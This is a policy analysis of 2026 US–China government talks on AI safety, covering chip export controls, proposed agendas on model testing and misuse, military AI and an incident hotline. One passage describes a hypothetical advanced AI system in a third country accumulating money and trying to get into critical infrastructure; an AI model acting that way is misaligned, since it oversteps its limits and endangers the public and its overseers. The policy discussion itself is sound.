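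Triolo was right that the memo would annoy people in Beijing. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the company's advice to Washington on how to contain Chinese AI "clearly outside its lane". The newspaper belongs to China's science ministry, which had sent officials to Geneva. But China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the new official talks five days after the memo appeared, so the offence did not stop Beijing from agreeing to meet. It could still make Chinese engineers less candid during the talks, which is closer to Triolo's worry and much harder to observe.

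Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions whether a large American lead would make AI safer. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he cites a model of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues, though the passage he quotes concerns the number of competing teams, not the size of the leader's advantage. His stronger objection is that tighter chip controls will damage cooperation, especially if governments come to rely on features built into chips to check what other countries are doing with them. He doesn't explain why, but such checks would presumably be harder to arrange once China had switched to its own chips. Ding allows that the controls may be worth this damage and asks only that Anthropic admit it.

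The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) goes further and calls it incoherent to deny China chips while seeking a worldwide slowdown in AI development that would need China's help. That is too harsh, because Anthropic's plan to seek the lead first and cooperation afterwards is coherent. Its weakness is the assumption, which McGuire shares, that China will be more willing to cooperate after several more years of American pressure.

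### Chips for safety

Mallaby supported the controls when they were new. He changed his mind partly because of an eight-day book tour of China in 2026, during which people kept bringing up AI safety unprompted. He had about thirty conversations on AI, mostly with academics and people at technology companies. He reports his translator's warning that this was an elite discussion and that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but accelerating AI development.

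On the podcast, Mallaby argued that in 2022 Washington had to choose between treating China as the main danger and recruiting it to help keep powerful AI away from terrorists and rogue states. By cutting off China's access to chips, he said, Washington gave up the second option. McGuire replied that the Biden administration had considered the joint approach and rejected it, because officials thought the United States could gain a lasting lead and did not expect China to act in good faith. He also denied that rivals must ease off before they can cooperate. During the Cold War, he said, Washington quietly worked with Moscow on locks to prevent anyone from arming a stolen nuclear weapon.

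In the Wire China interview, Mallaby calls the controls "an act of aggression" but says he would not drop them unilaterally. He would offer to loosen or remove them as a "sweetener" if a safety pact required it. Under the pact, both governments would review models before release, much as regulators review medicines, and neither would allow powerful models that anyone can download and modify. He thinks other countries would have to go along because none of them can build advanced AI without American or Chinese technology.

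The value of this bargain depends on how much the controls hurt China. Mallaby thinks they have slowed it only a little, but in that case Beijing has little reason to make concessions to have them lifted. If Chinese developers are right that a shortage of computing power is holding them back, the offer is worth far more to Beijing, but Washington would also be giving up far more. Beijing could also abandon a safety promise at any time, while the chips it had received would keep working for years. The slow start to H200 sales suggests that China would want much better terms than Trump has offered so far.

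Singer writes that Washington should reject any deal that trades chips for safety in 2026, as it did in 2024. He says little about why, but the rest of his article suggests that if China now takes extreme risks seriously for its own sake, the United States does not need to offer chips for its cooperation. This reasoning holds for exchanges about how to test models, but it is weaker for Mallaby's pact, which would require China to stop releasing its best models openly. Those releases are an important part of how Chinese companies win users abroad.

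MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid the trade by discussing export controls in a separate forum. Under their plan, each side would share safety methods that it has its own reasons to use, so there would be nothing to bargain over, and even members of Congress who want tighter controls could support the meetings. They would apply the same rule to Washington, whose officials should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese models, for instance by pressing China to abandon open release. McGuire also wants chips kept out of the safety dialogue, but he would tighten the controls while the two sides talked, and Beijing is unlikely to treat the controls and the talks as unrelated.

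The two governments have so far done the opposite of what MacCarthy and Schonander recommend. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads for the United States on both trade and AI, and the September 2026 AI dialogue took place as part of the trade consultations.

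## What experts want later rounds to address

Most of the Americans who advised on the new talks in 2026 wanted a narrow agenda. They disagreed about which risks belonged on it, whether the two governments should try to agree on anything, and how officials should reach each other between meetings.

### Which risks to discuss

Singer would begin with how to test models for extreme risks. He compares this to crash-testing cars before they go on sale, but the tests for AI are new and largely unstandardised. A model can also change after its release, as developers update it and users discover new abilities. Officials could compare how they organise red teams, the people who try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weaknesses. Singer would have each side withhold its techniques for getting models to disclose sensitive data, and any specialist knowledge that could increase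 the danger, for instance in biology.

Officials may struggle to tell which material is safe to share. Sheehan, who also wants the two sides to share testing methods, admits that working out how to test for an ability can come close to working out how to build it. As a rule of thumb, he says that if a technique makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it. But nobody can measure safety that precisely, so the rule offers a general priority but can't settle particular cases. Where technical exchanges seem too risky, Sheehan suggests officials discuss only their general approach to testing.

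MacCarthy and Schonander propose a short list of technical risks. Two involve the misuse of AI, either for cyberattacks or to help make or use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The third is unreliability, such as defective code or a mistaken recommendation that causes catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. Unreliability may be the easiest to discuss because neither government has to reveal much about its offensive abilities. MacCarthy and Schonander also propose that the two sides work on securing openly downloadable models, because users can modify them without the developer's knowledge.

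These experts would leave Chinese access to American models off the agenda, although it could help Chinese institutions defend against hackers. Anthropic's chief executive had already refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos, and by July the US government was restricting its successor, Mythos 5, to approved American users.

Others would start with the armed forces. In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, the former State Department official, call military AI the most tractable subject because both countries want to avoid unintended escalation. They think misuse is harder to discuss because of distrust over COVID-19 and Beijing's use of AI against dissidents. To go beyond the 2024 nuclear statement, they suggest that working-level experts settle what human control over nuclear weapons means in practice, and that the talks expand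 to conventional weapons. The two militaries could then discuss what to do if an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target, or if one country's drone ship collides with the other's.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says a total ban on AI in nuclear command and control is unrealistic. If he is right, both militaries will use some AI there and the experts would have to discuss which uses are acceptable, which makes the working-level talks look especially useful. The talks on conventional forces would be harder, because armed forces gain a good deal from AI in targeting and planning and won't want to describe how they use it.

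### Two studies of possible topics

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looked for common ground in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024. They included regulations, technical standards and company papers. Researchers read them line by line in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed. Two of the researchers then separately graded how far the countries' views overlapped on each topic and settled their disagreements by discussion.

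| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, academics and others |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
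| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The moderate grade for dangerous capabilities does not reflect an important difference between the American and Chinese approaches. American officials asked how much a model would add to what a would-be weapon-maker could already find on the internet. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models on hazardous chemicals, but treated them as a type of forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. Officials from the two countries could therefore agree to test for chemical risks and then run quite different tests. This is a good argument for Singer's plan to compare the tests.

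Siddiqui and colleagues would have officials discuss tests for capabilities that matter to national security and how to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. They would send reliability to technical standards bodies and watermarking to industry groups. They base this advice partly on signs of agreement in Track II talks, not simply on which topics have the most overlap.

The study describes the two countries as they were just before Geneva. Nine US executive branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages. The most prominent of the nine, Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, is no longer in force. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that common ground on a topic doesn't make it the most valuable one to discuss.

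Shortly before the September 2026 summit, the newsletter ChinaTalk published a survey by Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat and a fellow at the research group GovAI. Seven former US officials with experience of government talks with China and six participants in Track II or AI safety work rated twelve topics from 1 to 5. They scored each topic once for feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would lead to meaningful progress, and once for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

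Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about almost everything. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led:

- AI help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
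- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

The topics of weapons, biosecurity and non-state actors overlap so much that one working group could cover them all. Kimmel recommends starting there, with exchanges of information that require little of either government, because officials can discuss these threats in technical terms and the two governments' interests mostly align.

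With so few respondents, the exact ranking means little. If one of the seven officials had changed a score from 1 to 5, the group's average would have risen by more than half a point. Kimmel found the respondents through professional contacts and referrals, and all the former officials were American, so none had negotiated for Beijing. Some of the topics also came from Siddiqui and colleagues, so the survey does not independently confirm their choices. The survey is better evidence that people who have negotiated with China expect less from official talks than people who work on AI safety do, though even that difference could partly reflect whom Kimmel happened to know.

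### Exchange or agreement

Sheehan calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of its own systems for its own reasons, whatever the other did. The talks would help both do this better and show each government what precautions the other was taking. He expects that without this information, leaders on both sides would assume the other was ignoring safety to win the race. He thinks Americans could learn from China's experience of registering and testing models, without copying its censorship. He treats a binding agreement as a bonus and concedes that his approach may be insufficient if the technology becomes dangerous enough.

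MacCarthy and Schonander take up the same idea and reject two more ambitious ones. McGuire wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, America's. Triolo wants a way to manage crises, with red lines covering cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone red lines until the two sides had gradually rebuilt some trust. The R Street Institute recommends holding talks without signing any agreements.

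Some subjects on Triolo's list have much better prospects than others. Both governments want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but they have opposing interests in model theft, since American companies accuse Chinese ones of copying their work. A promise on theft could easily fail, as did the 2015 cyber agreement between Barack Obama and Xi. Each government promised not to steal trade secrets with the intent of giving its companies an advantage. Kimmel calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

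Kimmel is also sceptical of Plan A, a proposal for a deal with China that includes declarations of computing power and a pause in AI training by 2029. Its supporters draw on arms control, but Kimmel points out that China now seems to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating from a weaker position. He also suspects China would see such a deal as covert containment.

The 2015 agreement is a reason to be wary of promises that nobody can check, but exchanging information has limits too. It helps when a government wants to reduce a risk but doesn't know how, as may often be true of testing. It helps much less when a government knows what to do but doesn't want to accept the drawbacks. Sheehan's approach therefore seems right for the next few rounds, while the two sides are still learning how to test their models, but it offers little help when a precaution would make one country lose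 its place in the AI race.

### Contact in an emergency

Experts have proposed an AI hotline since just after the Geneva talks. In June 2024 an article on Lawfare, a legal and national security website, described a scenario in which an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The US military might want to tell China's that the drone's actions were unintended. In another scenario, China learns that an advanced system from a laboratory in a third country is accumulating money on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. The two governments might then have only minutes to act together.

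Existing US–China hotlines are too slow for AI incidents. A call on the Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice, according to Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. The officials who run such hotlines may also lack the expertise to judge how serious an AI incident is, and the two governments have no shared definition of one.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a permanent body that would do some of this work in advance. Officials would agree on terms, regularly share information about risks and incidents, set procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents together afterward. A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups that include technical officials and people from industry. Godek and Elmgren model the body on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under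 which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. They think such arrangements last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit.

Agreeing on what terms mean may take longer than it sounds. Kimmel notes that Xi's July 2026 call for "secure and controllable" AI could have referred to protecting users or to protecting China's own technology from foreign threats.

A more serious doubt about an AI hotline is whether anyone would answer it. During the spy balloon incident of 2023, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Logogram adds that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline also went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Lucy Luo, in a commentary for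 Carnegie, wants an AI hotline to address the shortcomings of earlier crisis channels.

Better equipment or shorter notice would not have helped in those cases if Beijing had decided not to talk. Each incident was also a public quarrel, and taking the call could have looked weak. Beijing would have more reason to answer a warning about a runaway system in a third country, or a model that criminals had stolen, because it would need the information. An AI-enabled cyberattack that each side blamed on the other would be much more like the balloon incident. The line is therefore likely to work best for accidents and shared threats, and Washington shouldn't count on it in a confrontation.

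Regular contact might help. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. But regular talks can also be cut off. China suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues and the climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022.

### Who should attend

MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts from the relevant agencies, to avoid the mismatch they believe spoiled the Geneva dialogue. In July they repeated a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top leadership body. Someone that senior could commit the Chinese government to more than a diplomat could. Triolo thinks sending such a senior official would help only if both sides also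 brought people who know about cyber operations, intelligence and the work of AI laboratories.

Companies have much of that knowledge. Singer wants the US government to work closely with the leading developers, partly so that officials don't accidentally give away trade secrets or sensitive information. Kimmel would start by asking the public which safety efforts would be less successful without the other government, using a request for comments like the one Washington issued for its new Board of Trade with China.

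Singer warns officials that companies have their own interests, such as Anthropic's interest in tighter chip controls. Written comments would let officials use a company's expertise without including the company in the talks.

### What the governments have taken up

After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. A similar subject later did well in Kimmel's survey. The first session took place in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations.

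Later that month, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments published almost identical sentences saying that they had established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the website ChinaTechNews, quotes both versions. The American one uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese one uses "AI", although the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

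Jeffrey Prescott, also writing for Carnegie, said the summit might be remembered as "a fatal blunder" at which both governments and the AI industry chose ceremony over action. His judgment is too harsh if the incident channel comes into use, since experts had been asking for one for two years. But Prescott was right that the leaders left most of the work undone. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In mid-November, EconoTimes reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

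On 10 November in New York, Bessent described the plan for the talks in more detail. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as Singer, Sheehan, and MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended. He also wanted them to discuss how to keep human judgment in command of the technology.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. The agreement moved the talks towards conventional weapons, as Stokes and Remler had wanted.

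But Bessent described the commitment in two ways. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version could require human involvement when a drone chooses a target, while the second would let the drone choose alone if a person had ordered the operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported a week later that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Settling this would also require the working-level talks that Stokes and Remler proposed for nuclear weapons.

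It is unclear whether the AI round promised for November took place as a separate meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
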